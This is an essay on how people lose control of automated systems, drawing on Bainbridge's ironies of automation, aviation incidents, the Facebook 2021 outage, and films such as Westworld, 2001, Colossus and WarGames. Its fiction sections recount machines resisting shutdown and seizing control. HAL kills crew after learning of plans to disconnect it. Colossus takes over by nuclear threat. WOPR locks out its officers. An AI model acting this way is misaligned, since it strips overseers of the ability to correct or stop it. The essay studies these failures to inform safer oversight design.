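# How people lose control of automated systems: the Westworld control room and the real cases

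## What changes when people supervise a machine instead of doing the work

Automation means giving a machine a task that a person used to do, but it seldom removes the person. Airliners still carry pilots, and power stations, chemical plants and electricity grids still have operators, but they now spend much of their time watching equipment do the work. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a machine performs the task while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed.

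An autopilot holding altitude is an everyday example. The pilot selects a height, say 18,000 feet, and switches on altitude hold. The autopilot then makes the small corrections the pilot would otherwise make by hand. The pilot's remaining job is to check the altimeter from time to time and take the controls if the aircraft drifts.

Pilots do not always keep checking their instruments when the autopilot is flying. In a confidential safety report later published by NASA (1978), an Air Force Reserve crew described flying a C-130 transport on a trip of more than eight hours when a controller in Houston asked them to verify their altitude. They should have been at 18,000 feet, but the altimeters showed 17,000 and the aircraft was sinking at about 150 feet a minute. If that rate had been steady, they had been descending for more than six minutes. The pilot remembered switching on altitude hold,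 but disconnected the autopilot without checking whether the function was still on, and so could not tell what had gone wrong. The pilot wrote that after several hours of perfect performance, there is a tendency to leave altitude out of the regular instrument scan.

*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), an early survey of the problems of automation in airliner cockpits, cited Michael Crichton's *Westworld*, the 1973 film about an amusement park full of robots, as an example of the public's exaggerated fears. Wiener and Curry saw no sign that a computer-based society had gone wrong in that way, or that it would. They found more ordinary problems, in which crews missed failures, lost practice, or could not correct a device once it was running.

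### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of why supervising a machine is difficult is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper mainly covers process industries such as chemicals and power generation, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

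Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that designers who regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient will automate whatever they can. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of duties, with little thought given to the support a person needs to do them. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called this automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and the operator's role becomes a by-product.

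Wiener and Curry recount an accident that shows how a designer's attempt to remove human error can go wrong. The Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, had a device that sensed a loss of engine power on take-off and turned the propeller blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine in an emergency. Soon after a Swift Aire Lines flight left Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism triggered the device on the right engine, which had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and people died when the plane came down in the Pacific.

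Automation leaves the operator two kinds of task, watching and taking over. In vigilance experiments published in 1950, Norman Mackworth found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded from this that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But somebody must then notice when the alarm has failed, and operators will not watch equipment closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

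Bainbridge called supervising a computer that makes decisions "an impossible task". The computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the job, in which case it is unclear on what basis the operator should accept or reject the results.

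Mackworth's experiments support conclusions about control rooms less firmly than her wording suggests. As Wiener and Curry had pointed out, vigilance research dealt mainly with simple perception, such as detecting a light, whereas a pilot checking the fuel has to reason. If the destination is 100 miles away, the aircraft flies at 200 miles an hour and the engines burn 100 gallons an hour, the flight needs another 50 gallons, so 40 in the tanks is not enough. Wiener and Curry considered it an open question whether this kind of monitoring gets worse over time in the same way.

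Bainbridge described how an experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the judgement of how far to move a control and when. A formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring an automatic process may therefore have become an inexperienced one. An operator in this position who takes over manual control may make the output swing, and will then find it hard to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing it.

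Supervisors also lose knowledge of the plant, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information. Takeovers tend to happen when something is already wrong and unusual actions are needed, so the operator needs more skill than normal despite having had less practice. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of automatic plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills that later generations would not have.

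Bainbridge proposed several remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator, though a simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults. A process that is simple and cheap to stop can shut down automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot, and some faults develop within seconds, too fast for any person to respond. If a reliable automatic response to such a fault is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process at all. Written procedures cannot cover every event, so companies train operators to follow instructions and then depend on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't apply. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

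*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Some of the evidence it cites favors automation. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Wiener and Curry credited the ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is in danger of hitting terrain, with a dramatic fall in these collisions after 1974. Automation can reduce accidents overall and still leave people poorly equipped to handle the ones that remain.

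### Failing to notice, lacking the skill, being locked out

A supervisor may not notice that anything is wrong. In automation complacency, people check an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants, so they miss a failure or catch it late. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's advice, or on the lack of a warning, instead of looking at the evidence. The two overlap. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that both depend on where people direct their attention and that both occur in experts as well as beginners.

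One of the two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes is the omission error, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. One crew in the NASA reports had clearance to climb to 6,000 feet but set their altitude reminder, a device that signals when the aircraft nears or leaves a chosen height, to 8,000. They were passing 7,800 feet when a controller asked for their altitude. The device could not signal that the number entered was wrong, and the report mentioned the crew's "increasing dependence" on it.

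A commission error means acting on wrong advice from the machine. As a Texas International DC-9 accelerated for take-off at Denver, the control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift. Airspeed and the angle of the nose were normal. The crew believed the warning and braked at about 150 knots. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and was severely damaged, and some people were injured. The crew's decision is hard to blame on bias. Wiener and Curry thought the pilots, who had a split second to decide, probably had little choice but to treat the alert as genuine, even though both had experienced false alerts before.

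Some faults give a supervisor very little to notice. A silent failure leaves displays and alarms looking normal. In May 1976 the radar processing at the Miami air traffic control centre failed for five minutes, and the "display frozen" message that should have warned the controllers also failed. Their screens looked normal throughout (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The autopilot of a Pan American Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic once disengaged so gently that the aircraft entered a steep spiral and lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

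A related confusion is over modes, the states of an automated system in which it responds differently to the same input. An autopilot corrects a loss of height when altitude hold is on, but may let the descent continue when it is off. A pilot who is mistaken about the mode can therefore misjudge what the aircraft will do, even while looking at the right instruments.

Skill loss is a separate problem, in which the person sees that something is wrong but can no longer do the task well because a machine usually does it. In 1980 Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited loss of flying skill, though airline instructors had noticed it in training. Co-pilots from highly automated wide-body jets often became captains on older, simpler aircraft. One training manager wrote that good co-pilots with as little as eight or nine months on the Lockheed L-1011 showed "inactivity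 or complacency" when they went back to the Boeing 707, and that the airline had doubled their training time on the route. This is one manager's letter, and it does not separate lost skill from a changed attitude. Many pilots had apparently reached a similar conclusion on their own and regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice.

Lock-out occurs when people know they must intervene but the system's design prevents them. The system does not allow an override, in which a person replaces the machine's action with their own, or does not allow it in time. In one mild case, a crew entered a northern latitude instead of a southern one into their inertial navigation system, which works out an aircraft's position from its movements. They found the mistake after take-off, but nobody could reset the system in the air, so they had to fly back.

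In another incident, a pilot approaching San Francisco deliberately steepened the descent because the wing flaps had stuck. This set off the ground proximity alarm, which had no silencing switch, and the crew could not talk to each other or to the tower over the noise. They landed safely, and the pilot's report, which Billings and colleagues printed in full, asked for a way to silence the alarm's voice. More vigilance or practice would not have given either crew the control they lacked.

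People sometimes override a machine that is right. Parasuraman and Riley called the neglect of automation "disuse" and traced it largely to false alarms. False alarms can outnumber real ones partly because faults are rare. Suppose that a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, that an alarm always detects it, and that the same alarm goes off wrongly on one flight in 100. Over 10,000 flights there will be about 101 alarms, and 100 of them will be false. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm will usually be right, but it will also ignore the one real fault.

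People can similarly lose attention when they approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. This is called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the term and Bainbridge's argument to people who oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps and ask their users to approve some of them.

### How complacency became a term in aviation

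The word "complacency" entered the subject through incident reports, before researchers had a good way to measure complacency itself. In April 1976 NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, controllers and others could report dangerous events in confidence. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Billings and colleagues already listed automation among the problems that needed study, since its potential for causing serious trouble "may not be fully understood". Accident investigators also used the word. The International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* includes a seminar paper titled "Complacency - It Kills".

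The reporting system's definition of complacency, which later researchers quote, is self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. This definition combines a feeling, a belief and a behavior. An analyst reading a report can see that a pilot failed to check an instrument, but has to infer the self-satisfaction.

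In NASA's study of altitude alerts, analysts picked out 32 incidents involving the alerting device from 6,511 reports. All were departures from the correct altitude. The analysts listed complacency as a factor in only one and distraction in 23. Even so, several pilots said that having the device made them less aware of their altitude, and the analysts agreed. The designers had meant it as a backup, but it had become more than that, "as do most such aids if they function reliably".

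The device was also a poor alarm. It gave the same signal when an aircraft approached its assigned altitude as when it strayed from it, and one short-haul pilot estimated that each pilot heard the sound about 360 times a month. In 18 of the 32 incidents, an air traffic controller was the first to notice the error, while the alert was the first sign of it in only one. These figures don't measure how often the alert failed to help, because the reports were voluntary and unverified, and crews had little reason to report flights on which it worked.

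Critics object that complacency lacks a precise definition and only appears to explain what happened. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, notes that the use of the term is sometimes disputed. A pilot who looks less often at a very reliable instrument may be dividing attention sensibly among several tasks, but after an incident it is easy to call that trust unjustified. Judging whether someone was complacent requires knowing how often they checked and how often they should have, given the risk of failure.

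## The control room in Westworld (1973)

Michael Crichton wrote and directed *Westworld*, which MGM released in August 1973. Wiener and Curry use the film as an example of exaggerated fears. It takes place at Delos, a resort where guests pay $1,000 a day to live among lifelike robots in imitations of ancient Rome, medieval Europe or the American West. Guests can fight the robots or have sex with them, and announcements on arrival assure them that nothing can go wrong. People mostly remember the robot gunfighter that hunts a guest through the park, but the film also shows the staff who run the robots from underground. They lose control of the robots and then cannot get out of the control room.

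The control room staff exercise supervisory control. The robots play their parts without help, while technicians decide the day's events, watch on video screens and reprogram a robot when a guest wants something new. Williamson's *An Escape into Reality* compares the room to NASA's mission control. *Westworld (1973)*, a commentary on the film's engineering from Robotics Through Science Fiction, praises the film for showing how many people it takes to keep complex robots running. It uses the film to illustrate what the engineer David Woods calls the substitution myth, the idea that a machine can replace a person without creating other work.

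### How the failure unfolds

In Scraps from the Loft's *Westworld (1973)*, a transcript of the film's dialogue, a supervisor reviews the breakdown figures at a staff meeting. From opening day, the rate had matched the computers' prediction of 0.3 malfunctions per 24 hours of operation, or about one every three days if that figure covers the whole resort. About six weeks before the meeting, the rate in Roman World doubled in a week. Earlier faults had mostly been minor, but more were now in the robots' central systems. The staff found and corrected a problem with humidity control, but breakdowns kept rising and spread to Medieval World and then to Western World. The supervisor compares the pattern to an infectious disease, though a colleague finds it difficult to believe in "a disease of machinery".

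A robotic rattlesnake then bites a guest, John Blane, although it is programmed not to strike. Technicians examine the snake but find no damage or tampering and cannot identify a cause. At a second meeting, one person proposes closing the resort for a month, and another calls that rash. They decide to turn new guests away, claiming that the resort is overbooked, and to keep looking after the guests already there. One of them insists that they can still ensure the guests' safety. Meanwhile, the repair staff are fitting the robot gunfighter, known as the Gunslinger, with infrared vision and more sensitive hearing.

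Next a robot servant in Medieval World refuses a guest's advances. The technician watching notices at once and sends the robot for repair, where the staff again find nothing wrong. One of them asks whether the resort will close. A colleague answers that the directors think closing now "would hurt tourist confidence".

The following morning the Black Knight, a robot that should lose a staged sword fight, kills its human opponent. The control room orders a shutdown, but the robots' circuits do not respond. The technicians cut the power to the robots, which keep running, and then cut the main grid. In Western World the Gunslinger shoots Blane dead and sets off after Blane's friend, Peter Martin. The technicians cut the grid deliberately, although The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says they shut down the three worlds' power inadvertently. In the dialogue, a technician asks whether to cut the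 main grid and the supervisor replies, "Shut it all down." They had not expected so much else to depend on it.

The robots turn out to be running on stored charge, which will last an hour in some and twelve in others. The supervisor orders the grid back on, but the relay switches that should reconnect it have apparently frozen. Somebody then asks how they will get out, since all the doors are electrically powered. The temperature in the room reaches 98 degrees Fahrenheit and oxygen falls to 17 percent, against about 21 percent in ordinary air. By the time Martin climbs down into the complex, the technicians have suffocated.

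### Faults in the design

The most serious fault is that the off-switch does not stop the machines. A shutdown command works only if the robot responds to it, and these robots no longer do. Cutting the electricity at Delos leaves the staff unable to intervene, while the robots can keep running on their stored charge for up to twelve hours. A better off-switch would be inside each robot, such as a simple circuit that disconnects the battery if the signal from the control room stops. Cutting the power would then have stopped every robot within moments.

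The resort has one safety device that works separately from the robots' programs, a sensor in the guns that prevents them from firing at anything with a high body temperature. It works when Martin tries his gun on Blane. The film never explains how the Gunslinger gets around it.

The exits and ventilation share a power supply with the machines that the staff are trying to stop. The supervisors therefore cannot cut the power, their last means of control, without trapping themselves. They also have no separate way to restore it, such as a generator or a switch they could close by hand. Operators of real electricity grids plan for this problem by keeping some power stations that can start without any outside supply, a capability called black start.

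The supervisor who raises the alarm also says that other computers designed some of the robots, and adds, "We don't know exactly how they work." This helps to explain why the inspections find nothing. The staff can count failures and see where they are spreading, but they cannot tell which robots are still safe. *We Don't Know Exactly How They Work* (Bigliardi, 2019) surveys critics of the film, including Kevin LaGrandeur, who blames the deaths on robots deployed without thorough checks or adequate failsafe devices. The missing failsafe seems the worse omission, because disconnecting a robot's battery does not require understanding the robot, and it is difficult to check a machine that nobody understands.

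Critics disagree about what is wrong with the robots. Williamson takes the Gunslinger's behavior as a sign of life, with the machines asserting their independence from their makers. In *Behind the Scenes on Westworld*, published in *American Cinematographer*, Lightman (1973) describes a Gunslinger that comes to enjoy killing. The dialogue doesn't favor either reading. Characters compare the problem to a disease and use the phrase "central mechanism psychosis", but nobody ever finds the cause. The control room cannot stop the robots, whether they are broken or rebelling.

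### Noticing the problem and putting off the decision

These technicians are not complacent about checking the machines. They record the breakdown rate, separate minor faults from central ones, and test an explanation, then drop it when the rate keeps rising. They learn of the snake bite soon enough to order the snake removed, and they notice the servant's refusal as it happens. When the sword fight turns deadly, a supervisor is watching and orders the shutdown.

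The control room shows some signs of routine. As the resort starts up one morning, a technician orders scrambled eggs, bacon and cinnamon toast for Console 3. Somebody then notices that one unit has no electrical grounding and suggests a bypass. A supervisor might have learned something by inspecting that unit more thoroughly, but nothing in the film links it to the deaths.

The directors' mistake is deciding to keep the park open. According to a 1975 review in Jump Cut, they do not consider the breakdowns serious until robots begin refusing to behave as programmed. Even then they only stop admitting new guests, and they leave the current ones among the robots. They want proof of danger before they will close the park, but they keep it open without proof that it is safe. Nobody knows why the robot snake struck. Those who want to stay open treat this as a problem for the repair shop, but it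 is also a reason to doubt every other robot.

The staff had an easier way to stop the robots than cutting power to the grid. Technicians collect and repair the robots overnight, and the control room starts the resort each morning with a countdown. The staff could have left the robots off on the morning after the snake bite, or the one after the servant's refusal. Bainbridge describes simple processes that can be stopped cheaply, and an amusement park is closer to one of these than an aircraft is. Closing would have lost Delos revenue and hurt its reputation, but it would not have endangered people the way stopping an aircraft in flight would.

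By the time the supervisors act, they are locked out, and neither their commands nor their power switches stop the robots. Closer attention that morning would have gained them a few seconds at most. The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could similarly see their aircraft diving but could not overrule its software. The delay and the lock-out also made each other worse, because a resort without a reliable off-switch needed to close earlier than a resort with one.

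### What Crichton said about the film

Crichton gave much the same reading in an interview for Compute!'s *Reflections Of A New Designer*, published in February 1985. He pointed to a scene in which people discuss whether to shut the resort, though he said everyone remembered the robot running amok. "I think the movie was as much about that decision as anything," he said. He thought those people did not believe the disaster was really going to happen. He rejected the idea of technology as an outside enemy attacking humanity, and said that machines such as cars fail dangerously because people did not design them properly.

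He also reportedly meant the film as a warning about corporate greed. The line about tourist confidence fits this, and Reactor's *Westworld* (2026), an essay on the making of the film, attributes the delay to fear of bad press and lost revenue. According to the same essay, the film could have developed the theme further by doing more with the company's callousness. Greed is a different explanation from disbelief, since a greedy director may know the danger and accept it. The dialogue is consistent with both. At the second meeting the staff argue over whether they can protect the guests, and a technician passes on the directors' worry about business only later.

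Crichton gave other accounts of the film closer to its release. In his 1973 interview with Lightman, he traced the idea to a visit to the Kennedy Space Center, where astronauts were training to make their responses, and even their heartbeats, as predictable as a machine's. Disneyland's mechanical Abraham Lincoln, which stood up every 15 minutes to deliver the Gettysburg Address, was at the other extreme. He wanted to play with situations in which the distinction between person and machine blurs. In his introduction to the published screenplay, which Reactor quotes, he wrote that "our clear goal was entertainment". He described the film as a story about a shutdown decision about twelve years after its release, when he may have been answering critics who called him hostile to technology, but the film's scenes do support that description.

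### Doors that open when the power fails

Engineers who fit electric locks have to choose what the lock does when it loses power. A fail-safe lock needs electricity to stay locked, so it unlocks in a power cut, while a fail-secure lock needs electricity to unlock, so it stays locked. The US National Institutes of Health, in *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), recommends fail-secure locks for most of its doors, because otherwise an intruder could get past the security system by cutting the power.

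"Fail safe" and "fail secure" normally describe how the outside of a door behaves when the power fails. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) explains that most locks of either kind let people leave freely at all times, so keeping intruders out does not usually mean trapping staff inside. For example, an office door might have a card reader on the corridor side and an ordinary lever inside. In a blackout, a fail-secure lock keeps people in the corridor from entering, but anyone in the office can turn the lever and walk out. Delos could have had a secure control room that its staff were able to leave.

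The rules are stricter when an electric lock can hold people in. Under the 2024 model building codes, if a door's push bar works by switching off an electric lock, the door must also unlock for people leaving when the lock loses power, according to iDigHardware's *Decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026). New York City's building code, hosted online by American Legal Publishing, has the same requirement for exit doors that a motion sensor unlocks. Dementia units and newborn nurseries have good reasons to keep people inside and may use locks that patients cannot open, but the International Code Council, which writes the model codes, requires those locks to release on loss of power too.

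In February 1973, six months before the film's release, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) stated in its *Clarification of 1910.36(b)(4) and 1910.37(q)(6)* (1973) that people must be able to open locked exit doors from the inside without a key, using a handle or other simple release that is "obvious even in darkness". In a later case, a company had fitted its research building in Denver with an electronic device that staff had to press before the exit's panic bar would work. Hillenbrand (1981), writing for OSHA, ruled this a violation because people in a smoke-filled room might not find the device and would be trapped.

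The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) covers the Delos fault almost exactly. It bans any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if the device fails, and it requires a side-hinged door between any room and an exit route. The second rule matters because the technician in the film complains that the doors are electrically powered, and a door that only a motor can move will trap people when the power fails, even if nobody has locked it. The exceptions are prisons and mental health facilities, which may lock exits from the inside if the employer has a plan for getting people out and supervisors are continuously on duty, though at Delos the supervisors on duty were locked in themselves.

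A real control room with doors like these would therefore have broken the rules, but companies do install illegal locks, as the Denver case shows. The speed of the suffocation is harder to believe. A resting adult uses roughly 15 litres of oxygen an hour. In a sealed room 10 metres by 10 metres and 3 metres high, 15 people would take a little over two days to bring the oxygen down from 21 percent to 17, and more than a day even if fear doubled their oxygen use. Air with 17 percent oxygen is still breathable, roughly equivalent to the air 1,700 metres above sea level. In the film they die while the Gunslinger is still running on its stored charge, so within about twelve hours.

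### The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost control of their own network in a similar way, except that they were locked out of the building instead of in. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about seven hours. Most of what outsiders know comes from the engineering account the company published the next day.

Facebook (2021) traced the outage to its backbone, the tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable that link its data centres around the world. Engineers often take part of this network offline for repairs or upgrades. During one such job, somebody issued a command to measure the backbone's spare capacity, but it disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool that audited commands for such mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

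A second automatic response made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites ran servers for the domain name system, which turns a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. These servers used the border gateway protocol to announce to other networks how to reach them. A server that lost contact with the data centres was set up to withdraw its announcements, on the assumption that its connection was bad. That is sensible when one site fails, but with the whole backbone down, every site withdrew its announcements, and nobody could find the servers, which still worked.

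Unlike the Delos robots, the servers had a rule to stop when they lost contact with the center, and they followed it. A robot that can kill people should stop when nobody can command it. But if servers that all depend on one backbone each do the same, they can all go offline at once, so a response that is safe for one machine may be harmful when every machine makes it together.

The engineers quickly knew that something was wrong, but both their usual connection to the data centres and their separate emergency network were down. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages also relied on the address book that had just disappeared. Like the technicians at Delos, the engineers couldn't use their controls to fix the failure because it had disabled the controls too.

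Facebook then sent people to the data centres to restart the systems by hand. This took time because the company had designed the sites to be hard to enter and the equipment to be hard to alter, even in person. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*, employees elsewhere were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's security login. These barriers kept people out when systems failed, as a fail-secure lock is supposed to do, but those people included the ones with the skills to make repairs.

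The engineers did eventually get in, and they knew how to restart. Switching everything on at once risked a surge, since power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. Facebook had practised for this with "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills prepared the engineers well for the recovery, and they brought the load back gradually with no further large failures. But Facebook had never practised losing the entire backbone, so the drills hardly prepared anyone for the lock-out, as Bainbridge's point about simulators would suggest.

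Facebook argued that much better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. This may be right, but outsiders cannot easily check it. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the audit tool, a spokesman replied that the company had nothing to add to its published account. The exact command and the bug remain unknown. Facebook could have kept its security and still given engineers an emergency route that did not depend on the backbone. It had tried to do this, but it did not explain in its account why the emergency network failed at the same time.

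### The HBO series

The HBO television series *Westworld* (2016 to 2022) kept the film's park, the robots that guests may kill and the technicians who monitor them from a control center, but it changed the cause of the disaster. In the series, the robots gain memory and consciousness, and one of the park's founders deliberately starts their revolt. The *Westworld* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction contrasts the film, in which the danger ends when the Gunslinger is destroyed and the park shuts, with the series, which allows no such return to normal.

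## Other fictional overseers who lose control

Writers have imagined many other ways for people to lose control of a machine, and some are closer to real accidents than what happens in *Westworld*.

### The Machine Stops

In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. Its original engineers left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion. As people learn their own duties better, they understand less of their neighbors' duties, and by the time of the story nobody understands the whole Machine.

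Forster describes a whole society that has lost its skills. Like the later generations of supervisors that worried Bainbridge, his people have never done the work by hand. They have also lost the habit of seeing things for themselves. A famous lecturer warns against "first-hand ideas", and the authorities abolish the respirators needed to visit the surface, since hardly anyone wants to go.

The first failures are small. Vashti, another lecturer, hears gasping sounds in her music and complains to the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which carries out repairs. The committee promises to forward her complaint but will not tell her whether anyone else has complained. People therefore know about the faults they encounter themselves but cannot see whether faults are spreading. The staff at Delos could at least see this from their breakdown figures. After a while people stop resenting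 the music, the mouldy fruit and the stinking bath water. When Vashti's son recognizes the signs and tells her the Machine is stopping, she laughs at him.

Then beds all over the world fail to appear, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm had failed, and Forster asks the same about the repair system. The lecturer recommends waiting patiently for the Apparatus to recover. Some people also talk of teaching the inhabitants of Sumatra how the central power station works, even though it is in France.

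Nobody in the story is locked in. When communications fail, Vashti opens her door, which has a simple hinge and doesn't depend on the power station. The technicians at Delos needed a door like that. Opening it doesn't save Vashti, because the air in the tunnel outside is failing too, and people there are shouting for respirators that no longer exist.

### 2001: A Space Odyssey

In Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. In *Happy Birthday, HAL*, Garfinkel (1997) describes how the trouble starts. HAL reports a fault in a unit that keeps the ship in contact with Earth. The astronaut Dave Bowman fetches the unit, but neither he nor his crewmate Frank Poole can find anything wrong with it. They conclude that HAL is malfunctioning and talk in a sealed pod about switching it off, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole during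 a space walk, kills three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship.

Bowman and Poole act on HAL's warning, but they then test the unit and believe the test over the computer, so they do not show automation bias. Their mistake is leaving HAL in charge of the doors and the sleeping crew while Poole goes outside to put the unit back.

Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock that he can open from outside. He has no helmet, so he fires the explosive bolts on his pod, scrambles into the airlock, seals it and lets the air back in. He then disconnects HAL's higher functions one by one, but the other four crew members are already dead. The override works because HAL cannot hold the airlock shut or stop a person who has reached its circuits.

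Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name has a different lock-out. As Shmoop's *Dialogue With Hal* summarizes it, Bowman asks for manual control of the hibernation equipment so that he can wake the others. HAL suggests that Bowman is unfit and that HAL should take command, and gives in only when Bowman threatens to disconnect it. Bowman has begun to wake a colleague when he hears the airlock doors opening. He now controls the hibernation equipment, but HAL still controls the ship's air. A partial override may protect nobody if the machine still controls something the whole crew depends on.

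### Colossus: The Forbin Project

The builders of Colossus, a supercomputer in a 1970 film based on D. F. Jones's 1966 novel, leave no emergency way in. The United States hands its nuclear defense to the machine, which sits inside a mountain. Its designer, Charles Forbin, switches it on and closes a bomb-proof hatch behind him. According to Frame Rated's *Colossus*, officials then assure the public that human error is no longer possible and that nobody can tamper with the machine.

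In the plot summarized by Moria Reviews' *Colossus*, the Soviet Union turns out to have a similar computer, Guardian. Colossus demands a link to it, and the Americans agree. The two machines are soon exchanging material that no human can follow, so the President orders the link cut. Both computers fire nuclear missiles and use the threat of more to take over the world.

This lock-out is deliberate. If Colossus had an off-switch, an enemy who reached it could disarm the country. But the barriers that keep out a Soviet saboteur also keep out Forbin. Facebook's data centres had a milder form of this problem.

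Pynadath (2007), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a tongue-in-cheek guide to computer villains, uses who funded HAL and Colossus to explain why only HAL could be shut down. The space program behind HAL gave astronauts a way to deactivate it, while the military program behind Colossus mainly feared interference by people. Pynadath advises designers of evil machines to find sponsors who are "more paranoid about other people than about the technology itself". The officials in the Colossus film considered safety, but the only dangers they recognized were human error and sabotage, and sealing the computer was a reasonable defense against both.

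### WarGames

*WarGames* (1983) begins with a surprise test in which two officers in a bunker receive what looks like a real order to launch nuclear missiles, and one of them cannot do it. Officials find that 22 percent of launches failed this way, and they replace the crews with a computer called WOPR. The essay *40 years ago wargames* (2023) criticizes the officials for treating human morality as a defect to remove. In the film, General Beringer also objects and wants to keep people involved in the launch decision. We Are the Mutants' *Falken's Maze* (2016) contrasts him with John McKittrick, the computer's caretaker, who argues for automatic launch.

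The crews were not a strong safeguard, however. If they had received a mistaken order and behaved as they did in the test, 78 percent of the launches would have gone ahead. Headquarters is a better place to catch a mistake because officers there can compare a warning with other evidence before anyone sends an order.

In WarGames, a teenager breaks into WOPR and starts what he thinks is a game, and the simulated Soviet attack appears on the screens at NORAD, the command that watches for real ones. The staff briefly believe it, which is automation bias, and firing back would have been a catastrophic commission error. The screens correctly display what the computer sends them, but the staff cannot tell from the display whether the missiles come from a game or from sensors. When the simulation returns near the end of the film, Beringer holds back his missiles while his staff call bases that the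 screens show as destroyed, and people there answer.

WOPR then locks the officers out and searches for the launch codes itself. The decision to remove the silo crews matters most at this point, because headquarters finally has the right answer but nobody is left in the silos to refuse a launch. The danger ends only when WOPR has simulated the possible wars and found that none of them has a winner.

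The film's writers based Beringer on General James Hartinger, the commander of NORAD, whom they met on a visit there. They told MEL Magazine that Hartinger loved the message about keeping humans in the loop. TCM's *WarGames* quotes an interview in which the director, John Badham, said that the more authority people delegate to computers, "the more things we are abdicating". McKittrick openly proposes giving up control, and a general objects, whereas Forster's characters give it up over generations without anyone deciding to.

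### Jurassic Park

Crichton wrote about a dangerous amusement park again in his novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), in which a company creates dinosaurs on an island. A computer regularly counts them using motion sensors that cover 92 percent of the park, according to Jurassic-Pedia's *Computer Tally (C/N)*. It always finds the expected 238. The staff made all the dinosaurs female and are sure that the animals cannot breed.

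Ian Malcolm, a visiting mathematician, asks the control room to search for 239 animals, and the computer finds 239. He then asks for 300. The total climbs past 280 and ends about fifty above the number the staff released. Dennis Nedry, the programmer, explains that an operator can enter an expected number to speed up the count, and calls this "a convenience, not a flaw". The staff had always entered 238, and the program stopped counting at that number, so extra animals did not change the reading.

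The shortcut also weakened the alarm for missing animals, which the count was meant to provide. Suppose ten dinosaurs hatch and seven escape. The park then holds 241, so a search for 238 succeeds and no alarm sounds. Soon after the recount, the visitors see young velociraptors on a supply ship heading for the mainland.

This is a silent failure, and the staff make an omission error by taking the lack of an alert as proof that every animal is where it should be. LitCharts, in *Third Iteration: Control II*, notes that they also trust the result because the computer ran two surveys that looked for different things. A second survey adds little if both assume the same number of animals.

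The staff had other evidence. They had released one small species in three batches, six months apart, so a graph of the animals' heights should have had three peaks. It had one smooth hump, as a breeding population would. The island's rats had disappeared, and nobody had asked what was eating them. Nobody watched the park at night, when the raptors were active. Even during the recount, the owner, John Hammond, took the computer's message that it could not find 300 animals as proof that the extra ones were an error.

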